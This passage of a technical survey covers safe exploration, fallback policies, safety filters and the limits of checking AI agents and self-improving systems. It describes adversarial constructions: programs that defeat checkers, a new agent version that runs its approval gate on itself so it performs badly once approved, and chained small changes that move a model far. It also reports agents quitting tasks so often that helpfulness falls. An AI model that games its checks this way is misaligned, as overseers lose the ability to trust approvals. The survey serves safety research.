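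Situations are again points in n-dimensional space, and a situation's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward. Elsewhere the reward is unknown, but it changes by at most L for each unit of distance. When the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

Their first theorem shows that an agent can have infinite expected regret if it commits without looking at the distance. Suppose L is 1 and committing at distance d earns 1 − d. Let d be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. An agent that always commits on its first step loses only one point half the time, but its rare losses are large enough to make its expected regret infinite.

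The same proof works for any distribution of situations with an infinite average distance. It also covers agents that commit with some fixed probability, or that wait a fixed number of steps and then commit regardless. Standard algorithms for this kind of problem begin by trying every action at least once, so the theorem applies to them.

The other theorem shows that caution has limits. Suppose a run lasts T steps and every situation is at distance T. The policy may generalize perfectly, in which case committing always earns 1 point, or badly, in which case committing earns 1 − LT. The agent gets no evidence about which is true while it abstains. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that never commits misses out on 1,000 points if the policy is good, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 points if the policy is bad. Averaged over the two possibilities, every agent has an expected regret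 of at least 499.5. No agent can have sublinear regret in both cases.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works when most situations are less extreme. It does the following:

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, and divides the region into small cubes.
2. It abstains whenever the situation is outside the region.
3. Inside the region, it commits and keeps a running average of the rewards in each cube.
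4. If a cube's average is so low that even a generous allowance for error leaves it below zero, the agent never commits there again.

The agent is pessimistic about distant situations and optimistic about nearby ones. For a million steps in one dimension, the radius separating the two is about 13.8, and each cube is an interval 0.01 wide. Since the reward is positive at the origin and falls by at most L per unit of distance, no single mistake can lose more than about 14L points. The agent can tolerate several such mistakes while it learns which intervals to avoid.

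The bound on regret has two parts. What the agent loses while learning inside the region grows, up to constants, as

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1).

By abstaining outside the region, the agent loses at most T times the probability that a situation lies there. Both this loss and the learning term grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of situations, but progress can be very slow. Ignoring constants, the learning term is smaller than T only after about 25 million steps in one dimension and about 10^390 steps in ten dimensions.

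Liaw and Plaut also ran one-dimensional simulations of up to 500,000 steps. They compared their cautious algorithm with one that always commits, one that always abstains and a standard learner that ignores unfamiliarity. The standard learner did well when the policy generalized perfectly or when very unfamiliar situations were rare. It did terribly when the policy generalized badly and very unfamiliar situations were common, whereas the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations of these conditions.

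The two researchers acknowledge that the model defines a catastrophe relative to the length of the run. A loss of 14 points is minor in a run of a million steps, and any finite loss is minor in a long enough run. The trusted region therefore grows with the length of the run, so a robot with a longer working life may take larger single risks. This makes sense for losses of money but not for the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a grandmother's vase.

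The assumed limit on how fast rewards can fall may also be wrong where it matters most. Plaut gives the example of two cars that pass within inches of each other without damage, when being a few inches closer could have caused a fatal crash. A person can learn a great deal about danger from a near miss, but near misses are hard to represent in a model where similar situations have similar outcomes.

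### Baselines with room to spare

Other theorists also give the agent a safe fallback but have it explore differently. According to Liaw and Plaut, this work generally assumes that the harm from any one step is bounded and that the fallback policy satisfies the safety constraint by a known margin, or slack. The agent can then use this slack to experiment.

Suppose a robot may cause an expected 1 unit of damage per day. Its fallback policy causes 0.6 on average, and a day of experiments causes at most 5. If it experiments on a fraction p of days, chosen at random, it stays within its budget as long as

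5p + 0.6(1 − p) ≤ 1,

which allows p to be about 9 percent. If the fallback policy causes 0.96 units a day, the slack is a tenth as large and the robot can experiment on only about 1 percent of days. The theorems show a similar pattern, since their bounds typically get worse in inverse proportion to the slack. If the fallback policy has no slack, the robot can't experiment in this way at all.

The robot doesn't need to know which experiments are dangerous, because the bound on harm covers all of them, but the bound has to include the worst thing that could happen. If a day of experiments could end in a fire that counts as 1,000 units of damage, the robot with a slack of 0.4 can experiment about once every 2,500 days. If there is no limit to the damage, it can't experiment at all. Liaw and Plaut allow unlimited losses and need no slack, but they have to assume that rewards fall gradually with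 distance. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the task. A factory may know the most damage a machine can do in a day, while a doctor may know more about how risk varies between similar patients.

### Letting language models quit

The simplest fallback for a language-model agent is to stop working on the task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such agents are allowed to quit. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to give delivery access to Alice Smith without making clear which person they mean. An agent that tries to finish the task anyway might let the wrong person in.

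Twelve language models attempted 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test in which another language model simulates the tools, including bank accounts, medical records, smart locks and traffic controls. The requests are harmless in themselves but leave out important details, and the simulator looks for ways to make the agent fail. A language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

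Each model did every task under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting, and another added that the agent could quit at any time. The strictest required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or lacked the information or knowledge to act safely. A colleague who knew nothing about the test wrote the strictest set, so that the researchers couldn't tailor it to the tasks.

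Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 points, and the strict instructions raised it by 0.39, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The averages hide large differences, as these results for the strict instructions show.

| Model | Safety before and after | Helpfulness before and after | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
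| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and was about as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks that they would have failed or handled wrongly. Their inference fits the low initial helpfulness scores, but GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness. The six proprietary models' helpfulness fell by about 0.1 points on average, and small gains among the open models brought the overall average change closer to zero.

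None of the models followed the strict instructions literally, which would have meant quitting almost everything, since an agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence. They used some judgment about which risks to take seriously, and the small Llama model hardly reacted to the instructions at all.

The experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a reminder to be careful. Plaut, who took part in the study, says the group plans to add instructions that stress safety without mentioning quitting. The experiment also used a single set of simulated tasks and models from 2025 or earlier. Still, the gain took only a few sentences of instructions, which any developer can add today.

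Quitting works well in these tasks because the situation usually stays the same after the agent quits. In one task, a user asks an agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note. If the agent quits before making the transfer, the user still has the money, but quitting after sending it to the wrong address doesn't bring it back.

### When is doing nothing safe?

Liaw and Plaut's theorems assume that abstaining causes no loss in any situation. Abstaining can mean switching to any fallback policy, not just standing still. But a policy that is always safe can be hard to find for a machine moving among people.

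In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had already recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change their software so that they would remain stationary after a crash of this kind.

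Pulling over is often a good response to a minor collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. With a person under the car, pulling over was one of the worst things it could have done. The car had a better fallback, staying still, but to choose it the car would have had to recognize what had just happened. Adding more fallbacks doesn't remove the need for detection if the agent has to choose between them.

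An agent needs its fallback most when its understanding of the situation is least reliable, so the fallback has to be safe from every state the agent might be in at that point, including states it doesn't recognize. The backup controller in a safety filter meets this condition as long as the filter's model is right, because the filter keeps the agent in states from which the controller works. An agent that relies on an alarm also has to allow for what happens before the alarm goes off.

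Suppose a car's fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its detector waits for two seconds of unfamiliar readings before raising an alarm, the car travels another 40 m before it starts braking. Braking is then safe only if the road is clear for 80 m from the point where the situation became unfamiliar. If the car can count on only 40 m of clear road, it has to stay below about 12 m/s at all times, even on familiar roads.

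## Have the separate methods been unified?

In most methods for safe learning, the agent acts on its own until some test fails, and then something safer takes over. Some researchers have tried to turn this similarity into a theory by finding a single problem that contains the problems these methods address. Others have looked for a common mechanism, or for an architecture that fits every method.

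### A single problem

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the generalized safe exploration problem. The agent has to maximize its expected reward while making sure that, with probability 1,

g(s(t), a(t)) ≤ b(t) at every step t.

Here g is a cost between 0 and 1 that the agent doesn't know in advance, and b(t) is a threshold that can change from step to step. The agent learns each threshold only when that step arrives and must never exceed it, even during training.

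Three common safety problems have been proved to be special cases of a single problem, in which a threshold limits the cost of each step. A constant threshold gives a fixed limit on the cost of each step. Setting the threshold to whatever remains of a budget limits the total cost of every run. The third case limits the expected number of steps in unsafe states. For this, the cost of a step has to be the probability that the agent's policy puts it in an unsafe state at that step. An agent can calculate this only if it knows how the environment responds to its actions, which is usually what it is trying to learn.

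The generalized problem leaves out limits on expected total cost, and it covers chance constraints only through a stricter condition.

Wachi and colleagues also provide an algorithm, MASE. It estimates the cost of each action along with a margin of error, and allows the action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the threshold. Suppose the kitchen robot may do 1 unit of damage per run and has already done 0.7, so the threshold is 0.3. It estimates that its usual grip on a tumbler will do 0.2 units of damage, with a margin of 0.05, so it may use that grip. For a new grip, the estimate is only 0.1, but the margin is 0.4. The damage could be as high as 0.5, so MASE doesn't allow the new grip.

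If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop, which ends the run and returns the agent to its starting state. MASE then penalizes the action that led to the stop. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest margin of error among the available actions. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 if that margin is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.01. The penalty is therefore small when the agent stops because it is unsure whether its actions are safe, and large when it has reached a state where it knows that every action is unsafe.

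If the margins of error are all correct with probability 1 − δ, the agent stays within every threshold with at least that probability. In two simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 20, MASE never went over budget. Three standard algorithms still exceeded the budget after their training had converged, although they ended up earning more reward than MASE.

The guarantee depends heavily on the emergency stop. MASE checks only the cost of the next action, so it can let a car get too close to a wall to brake in time. The guarantee still holds there because Wachi and colleagues assume that the stop can always return the agent to its starting state, whatever state it is in. This is possible in a simulator but not on a real road. They acknowledge that emergency stops may be too expensive in hazardous or remote places, and they leave it to future work to develop an agent that learns its own way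 back. So the generalized problem brings several safety requirements together, but MASE solves it only where the agent can recover from every state.

### A single mechanism

Control engineers working on safety filters have sometimes reinvented each other's ideas under different names. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* that all these filters have the same parts: a fallback policy, a monitor that tests each proposed action, and a rule for changing the actions that fail the test.

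The monitor may approve an action only if the fallback could then keep the robot out of the failure set forever, under any disturbance within the assumed limits. In the simplest version, the robot carries out approved actions and otherwise follows the fallback.

The proof generalizes the step-by-step reasoning behind predictive safety filters. If the fallback is safe now, it will still be safe after the next step, whether the robot takes an approved action or follows the fallback. The robot must always be able to use the fallback, even if it never needs to.

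Hsu and colleagues derive the guarantees for several kinds of filter from this one theorem. With a control barrier function, the fallback is the action that raises the safety score fastest, which makes it easy to overlook.

The theorem also covers a robot exploring a building it has never seen. The robot treats every spot as a possible obstacle until its sensors show it is free, and it moves only if it could still brake to a stop within the space it knows to be free. If it can see 5 m of clear floor and brakes at 2 m/s², it has to stay below about 4.5 m/s. The robot doesn't need a list of obstacles, so it is as safe around objects its designers didn't anticipate as it is around a chair. But the proof assumes that nothing else in the building moves, and it covers only collisions.

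A common framework can also show how to improve a method. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a backup maneuver. Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could follow its main policy for one short interval and then switch safely to the backup. Gatekeeper searches for the longest time the robot could follow its main policy before switching. Because that search can include the short interval, gatekeeper allows the main policy wherever shielding does, and sometimes elsewhere. For example, a robot carrying a tray through a doorway may have nowhere to put it down now, but will reach a table in three seconds. Shielding would interrupt the robot, while gatekeeper would let it continue to the table.

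In one of their simulations, a robot had to get down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. With shielding, the robot followed its main policy 55.3 percent of the time, but it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it followed its main policy 87.5 percent of the time and reached the goal after hiding once. Kim and colleagues point out that all three filters still depend on a good backup policy and an accurate model.

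### Do mentors and pessimists fit the pattern?

The table below applies the same questions to the main methods in the earlier sections.

| Method | Source of knowledge | Trigger | Fallback | Guarantee | Admissible environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | A model and a failure set | The fallback might not be safe after the proposed action | Backup controller | Never enters the failure set | Disturbances stay within known limits, and the start is safe |
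| MASE | Cost estimates with margins of error | No action is certain to stay within the threshold | Emergency stop | Probably never exceeds a threshold | The stop works from every state |
| SOOPER | A cautious policy and a learned model | A pessimistic cost estimate exceeds the budget | The cautious policy | Expected cost probably stays within budget | Resets after each episode |
| Kosoy's agent | A list of hypotheses and a mentor | Under some remaining hypothesis, the mentor would never take the action | Mentor | Sublinear regret against the best policy | Finitely many states, and one hypothesis is true |
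| Plaut and colleagues' agent | A mentor's answers | No similar precedent, or a random check | Mentor | Sublinear regret against the mentor | Local generalization holds, and the mentor's policy is learnable |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimist | A list of world-models and a mentor | The worst case is worth nothing, or the mentor seems likely to do better | Mentor | Probably never the first to cause a given event | The list includes the real world |
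| Golden Handcuffs | A prior over programs, and mentors | Expected value is −1 or less, or a random check | Mentor | Never causes a simple event before a mentor has | The prior includes the real world |
| Liaw and Plaut's agent | Rewards it has observed | The situation is too unfamiliar, or past rewards nearby were poor | Abstaining | Sublinear regret | Rewards change gradually, and abstaining is harmless |

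The methods share an outline: each has a trigger and a fallback. But the theorem about filters doesn't imply the theorems about mentors, as we can see by trying to rebuild Plaut and colleagues' agent as a filter.

Let the failure set be the states in which the robot has added more than 0.032 to the risk the housekeeper would have run. The monitor counts each unaided action as adding L times the distance to the nearest precedent, and approves the action if the total stays within 0.032. The fallback is to ask the housekeeper, which adds no risk. This meets Hsu and colleagues' conditions, so the robot is safe. But if L is 1 and the nearest precedent is always 0.001 away, the robot reaches the limit after 32 unaided actions and has to ask for help at every step from then on.

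Under Plaut and colleagues' theorem, the robot can act alone about 968,000 times in a million steps for the same added risk, ignoring constants and logarithms, because only about 32 of those actions are mistakes and the rest are what the housekeeper would have done anyway. The robot never finds out which actions were mistakes. A filter has to justify each action when the robot takes it, whereas the theorem limits the total number of mistakes over the whole run. The filter would also need L as an input, which Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't.

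Cohen and Hutter's pessimist doesn't fit either, for a different reason. A filter's fallback has to keep the agent out of the failure set. If the failure set is "a certain event has happened", the mentor doesn't qualify as a fallback, because it is free to cause the event, and the theorem only concerns whether the agent or the mentor causes it first.

Mentors also teach, so some agents ask for help at random moments, even when they have no reason to suspect danger. A random intervention would be a defect in a filter, because the fallback only exists to prevent failures. Hsu and colleagues note that current filters usually ignore what the robot might learn later, which makes them too cautious.

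The guarantees also depend on how much the designers know at the start. Schoellig and colleagues compare ten families of learning-based controllers on this point. Model-free reinforcement learning, which needs no knowledge of how the machine responds, has no built-in guarantee. Gaussian processes can bound the probability that the machine violates a constraint, but designers must make assumptions about the form of the unknown function and the noise. Another family fits a combination of formulas that designers choose in advance, and its estimates can be overconfident if the designers choose the wrong formulas.

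### A single architecture

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader framework. Dalrymple was then at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
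- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the kitchen robot, the world model might describe how glasses break, how water flows and how people move. The specification might require the robot's chance of injuring anyone to be below one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the robot's policy meets this limit in the model.

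The definition is broad enough to include most of the methods in the table. A safety filter fits directly, with its failure set as the specification. The world model can be a set of models or a probability distribution over them, so the pessimistic guardrail fits too. Even the mentor theorems fit loosely if the world model is the set of all worlds that satisfy local generalization and the specification is to be nearly as safe as the mentor. But the definition doesn't provide a way to obtain any of these components. It is a format for stating guarantees, and each method still needs its own proofs.

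Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

Tests also give weaker evidence than they may seem to. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about three per million miles. Even that assumes driving conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

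The case against their architecture is that a proof about a model may not hold in the world. They require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. If the specification limits injuries, the model must therefore cover a self-heating mug that catches fire in the sink. If it leaves out such mugs, even a correct proof would not rule out a house fire. Bridge builders have an easier task because steel and traffic loads are much simpler to model than everything that might be in a kitchen.

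The specification is also a problem, because a rule that the robot must never harm anyone needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that neither is easy to formalize, but note that theoretical proposals exist and that designers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a distribution over them. This would help if the specifications had different gaps, but not if all of them overlooked the same danger.

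Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that guarantees promise an impossible "absolute safety" by arguing that a guarantee only states the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failures. This is a fair reply for a car that drives only on certain roads in certain weather, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose household robot, because nobody can list the conditions in every home.

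The world model may also contain errors that make the system look safer than it is. If two detectors each miss an obstacle one time in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use this kind of calculation to show how engineers can derive stronger bounds. But if glare blinds both detectors at once, the true rate could be close to one in a thousand.

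### Does every formalism leave something out?

Lehman and colleagues think this difficulty is more fundamental than the limits of any particular model. Researchers have to specify what can happen before they can optimize an agent, and a truly new event, in Lehman and colleagues' view, is one that nobody could have included in the specification. Before anyone invented the wheel, for example, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention without already having the idea.

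They argue that the usual ways of relaxing these assumptions leave the same job to the designer. In robust reinforcement learning, the designer has to decide how much the environment might vary. In meta-learning, where an agent practises learning new tasks quickly, the designer has to choose the range of tasks. An agent that optimizes hard against the designer's description may even become more fragile. They cite the 2007 mortgage crisis, which they attribute partly to models that assumed high-risk loans could not default together on a large scale, and to lenders who optimized against those models.

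Lehman and colleagues offer evolution as a counterexample, since it produces robust organisms without a formal model of risk. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and thrived in waters they had never encountered. Lehman and colleagues attribute this robustness to evolution constantly producing varied organisms, with unforeseen events eliminating those that can't cope. They contrast this with machine learning, where researchers mostly try to anticipate problems and train one policy to handle them.

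Evolution is a poor model for safety, though, because its robustness depends on organisms dying. We notice the mussels that thrived but not the species that died in the ballast tanks. Even trilobites, which lasted for more than 200 million years, went extinct. A manufacturer could copy evolution's variety by selling ten different designs of robot. A new kind of mug would then cause fires in a tenth of kitchens instead of all of them, but those fires would still harm the families who lived there.

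The theorems about pessimism and mentors more directly answer the claim that formal methods exclude unknown unknowns, because they cover classes of events that nobody has listed. For example, there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and with a large enough penalty the Golden Handcuffs theorem covers every event that any of them can recognize. So Lehman and colleagues are wrong if they mean that a formal guarantee can cover only dangers someone has anticipated.

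However, each theorem covers only a class whose boundaries are set in advance. The pessimists' theorems don't cover the frozen glass if the robot has no thermometer, and local generalization depends on a measure of similarity that someone has to choose.

Designers cannot avoid the problem by ruling nothing out. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues mention a model in which any state can follow any action. Under this model, every action looks equally dangerous, so the monitor can never approve one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis that allows anything to happen has the same drawback. To certify any action, designers have to exclude some possibilities, and the guarantee fails if one of those possibilities occurs.

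Lehman and colleagues leave open whether robustness to the unknown can be formalized, and say they would welcome work that disproves their thesis. They also point out that an aircraft with more fuel than it needs to reach its destination can cope better with many kinds of surprise, including ones that nobody on board has imagined. A designer could build similar reserves of time, battery power or empty counter space into a robot's plans. But the choice of reserve still depends on a guess about what might go wrong, since extra fuel helps if the airport closes unexpectedly and makes things worse if the aircraft catches fire.

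## Can an agent's safety be checked before it acts?

Dalrymple and colleagues want engineers to prove that a system is safe before anyone switches it on. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about what programs will do, and some researchers argue that whether an AI agent is safe is one of those questions. The theorems they rely on are correct, but some of their conclusions are too strong.

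### Solve a puzzle, then open the valve

Suppose an AI assistant writes small programs for the kitchen robot, and a checker has to approve each program before the robot runs it. The only rule is that a program must never open the gas valve. The checker can read the whole program and has no time limit.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, it opens a valve that should stay shut. Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved or disproved, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a checker that judged the program correctly would settle the conjecture.

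We can build a program of this kind from any program M that has no access to the valve and any input w. The new program runs M on w and opens the valve if M finishes, so it is safe exactly when M runs forever on w. A checker that was right about every program of this kind would therefore tell us whether any given program eventually stops on any given input.

This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. If some program D could, we could write a program P that runs D on P's own code, loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". D would be wrong about P in both cases, so D can't exist.

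In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it ever opens the valve. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of how the code is written, some of which are easy to check, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), replacing the valve with an action that harms people. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no procedure can always decide whether such a machine will cause harm, and therefore that nobody can guarantee its containment.

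### Why violations are easier to confirm than compliance

Pérez-Acle requires less of the checker, which may leave some programs undecided but must support each approval with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Finding the certificate may take arbitrarily long. Even so, no sound system of certificates covers every safe program. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running M while searching for a certificate for the program that opens the valve when M finishes. Either M would stop, or we would find a certificate showing that it never does.

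A violation is easy to prove by stating the number of steps after which the program opens the valve, because anyone can run the program for that long and check. Watching programs run will therefore eventually expose every unsafe one, but it can never confirm the safety of all the safe ones.

For two other kinds of rule, a checker can't always certify either compliance or violation. One is confidentiality, which requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret. Suppose the robot posts shopping lists online, and the secret is whether its owner is away. The checker runs the program once for each possibility. If the two lists agree so far, they may still differ later. If one run has posted "milk" and the other nothing, the second may still post "milk" later. If it never does, the program has leaked the secret, but waiting can't confirm that it never will.

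The other is responsiveness, which requires the program to answer every request eventually. A program that has answered its first thousand requests might not answer the next one, and it might still answer a request that has waited a year.

Pérez-Acle proves a general rule behind these cases. Compliance with a requirement about visible behaviour can be certified only if a finite record of what the program has done can show that it has complied, whatever it does afterwards. "The program publishes a signed statement before it does anything else" meets this condition. Designers can sometimes rephrase a requirement in this form, but most of our requirements for a safe robot are that it never does certain things, and a finite record can't show that it never will.

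Some safe programs remain uncertified however many rules we add. For any sound system of certificates, we can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the valve if it finds one. A sound system can't contain that certificate, because the program would find it and open the valve, which would make the program unsafe. The program therefore searches forever, and is safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for four simple certifiers, and each was about 940 characters longer than the certifier that couldn't certify it.

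### What a time limit changes

If the rule is only that the program must not open the valve within an hour, the checker can run the program in a sandbox for an hour to see whether it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster on every program. Any checker that finishes well within the hour is wrong about a program that runs that checker on its own code, then opens the valve if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing otherwise.

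Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers at time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each on the program written to defeat it. The checker that simulated the program for the full time was right at every limit, and the seven faster ones were wrong at every limit. The faster checkers included one that simulated it for half that time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, so a checker can in principle be certain what a program will do, but the check can take far too long. A program with m bits of memory either halts or begins repeating itself within 2^m steps, so the checker can run it for that long and see everything it will ever do. With 100 bits and a billion steps per second, this would take about 40 trillion years, and on some programs no checker that is always right can do much better.

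A robot is harder to check than Pérez-Acle's programs, which run alone on a computer. To simulate exactly what the robot does in an hour, the checker would also have to simulate the kitchen where it works.

### What a checker can still offer

A checker can be useful even if it rejects some safe programs. Suppose the owner needs fifty cooking routines, none of which uses the gas valve. The checker can approve exactly the programs that contain no valve instruction. It will reject some safe programs, such as one whose valve instruction never runs, but the owner doesn't need those.

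Pérez-Acle calls the programs that the checker has to approve obligatory. The set of programs it does approve, the admission set, has to satisfy

obligatory programs ⊆ admission set ⊆ safe programs.

Suppose a checker must accept every program in a chosen set of safe programs and must never accept an unsafe one. A checker that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some set includes all the chosen programs, excludes all the unsafe ones, and has a membership test that always finishes. If the checker may run forever on some programs, it only needs such a set whose members it can eventually confirm. For example, the Linux kernel accepts certain extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe.

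A simple test may exclude a large share of safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small machines, for which exact answers are available. A test that rejected any machine with a forbidden action anywhere in it accepted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, with 4 to 24 instructions each, to find out how often a short trial run gives the wrong answer. Among those whose true behaviour was known, 1.6 percent ever took the forbidden action, and most of these did so almost immediately. For the longest programs, an 8-step trial missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, and a 32-step trial missed 0.2 percent. Trials of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

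For confidentiality, however, the trial wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of compliant programs no matter how long it ran. In the cases that Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run had published more than the other whenever the trial stopped.

Programs that defeat a reasonable trial are therefore rare among random programs, but engineers don't choose a robot's policy at random. If they keep only the policies that pass a test, they may end up selecting for ways to pass it.

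### Agents that change after the check

A safety certificate for an agent's current policy doesn't cover the policy it has after further learning. Engineers can either check the agent together with its learning rule, so that the certificate covers every policy it might learn, or check every change before the agent adopts it.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic gates that approve or reject each change to an agent. It proves that no gate that always finishes can approve exactly the changes that improve the agent, because a proposed new version can run the gate on itself, then perform badly if approved and well if rejected. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person.

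A time limit prevents this trick. If the gate tests each version for T steps, running the gate takes more than T steps, so the new version can't finish running it before the test ends. But a series of approved changes can still make the agent worse. Suppose the robot does ten tasks correctly, but each takes slightly longer than the test allows, so its score is 0. An update makes one task fast and breaks another. The score rises to 1, so the gate approves the update. After five such updates the score is 5, but the robot can now do only five of the ten tasks. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

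*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves a related result about self-modification. For certain update rules that make some safe programs unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can be certified to stay safe only if it has stopped changing its behaviour.

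We can sometimes prove that an agent will never take a certain action, even if it keeps learning. Suppose a robot adds one recipe to its collection every day, and its update routine can only write recipes that don't include opening a particular valve. The robot's behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it will never open the valve.

### Why a risk budget limits good changes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, uses statistics instead of computability. A system proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate approves or rejects each one. Let δ(n) be the probability that the gate approves the nth change if it is dangerous, and g(n) the probability that it approves the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires

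δ(1) + δ(2) + … < ∞ and g(1) + g(2) + … = ∞.

The total risk has to stay finite, while the number of good changes that the gate can approve has to be unlimited.

The main assumption is that the distributions of safe and dangerous changes overlap. Whatever features the gate measures, any range of values that safe changes sometimes produce is also one that dangerous changes sometimes produce. In that case,

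g(n) ≤ C × δ(n)^β,

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. To approve fewer dangerous changes, the gate also has to approve fewer safe ones. If δ(n) falls as 1/n² or as any other power of n that keeps the total risk finite, then the total of g(n) is also finite, apart from a technical condition on how much the two distributions differ. The system almost certainly stops improving at some point.

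For example, suppose the gate scores each change. Scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for dangerous changes and 1 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The system will propose a million changes, and the designers allow a total risk of 1, meaning that the gate would approve one dangerous change on average if all million were dangerous. Each dangerous change can therefore have only a one-in-a-million chance of approval, which requires a passing score of about 4.75. With that passing score, the gate would approve only about 87 of the million changes even if all of them were safe.

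There is an exception when the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n). The total risk is still finite, but the gate may be able to approve an unlimited number of safe changes. This takes an extremely long time to matter, because with the same bell curves and total risk, going from 10,000 proposals to a million raises the maximum number of approvals only from 33 to 87.

The gate can do much better if engineers can show in advance that some changes are safe. Suppose they have verified that the robot's arm stays at least 10 cm from every glass in a fixed set of movements, and that each unit of change in its parameters shifts the arm's path by at most 2 cm. Then every change smaller than 5 units is safe for those movements, and the gate only has to measure the size of the change. Scrivens calculates that a gate of this kind could approve about 500,000 of a million safe changes, assuming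 that half of them are small enough.

The important difference is that the overlap assumption is false for small changes, because none of them is dangerous. The theorem limits gates built without knowing which changes are safe. Scrivens instead presents the difference as one between classifying changes and verifying them.

Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model. All 50 random changes within the approved distance were safe, but so were 92 of 100 beyond it. "Safe" meant only that a measure of the model's errors in predicting text stayed below twice its original value. The approved distance also relied on an estimated limit on the model's sensitivity.

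A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that all 18 classifiers tested on a self-improving controller failed to meet the two requirements. In another experiment, linking many small approved regions together let a language model with 7.6 billion parameters move 234 times as far as one region would allow, with no violations detected in 200 steps. The paper notes that this experiment tests the mechanism, not whether the definition of safety was adequate.

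### Can people trust a checker that is as capable as they are?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that does the checking itself. They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
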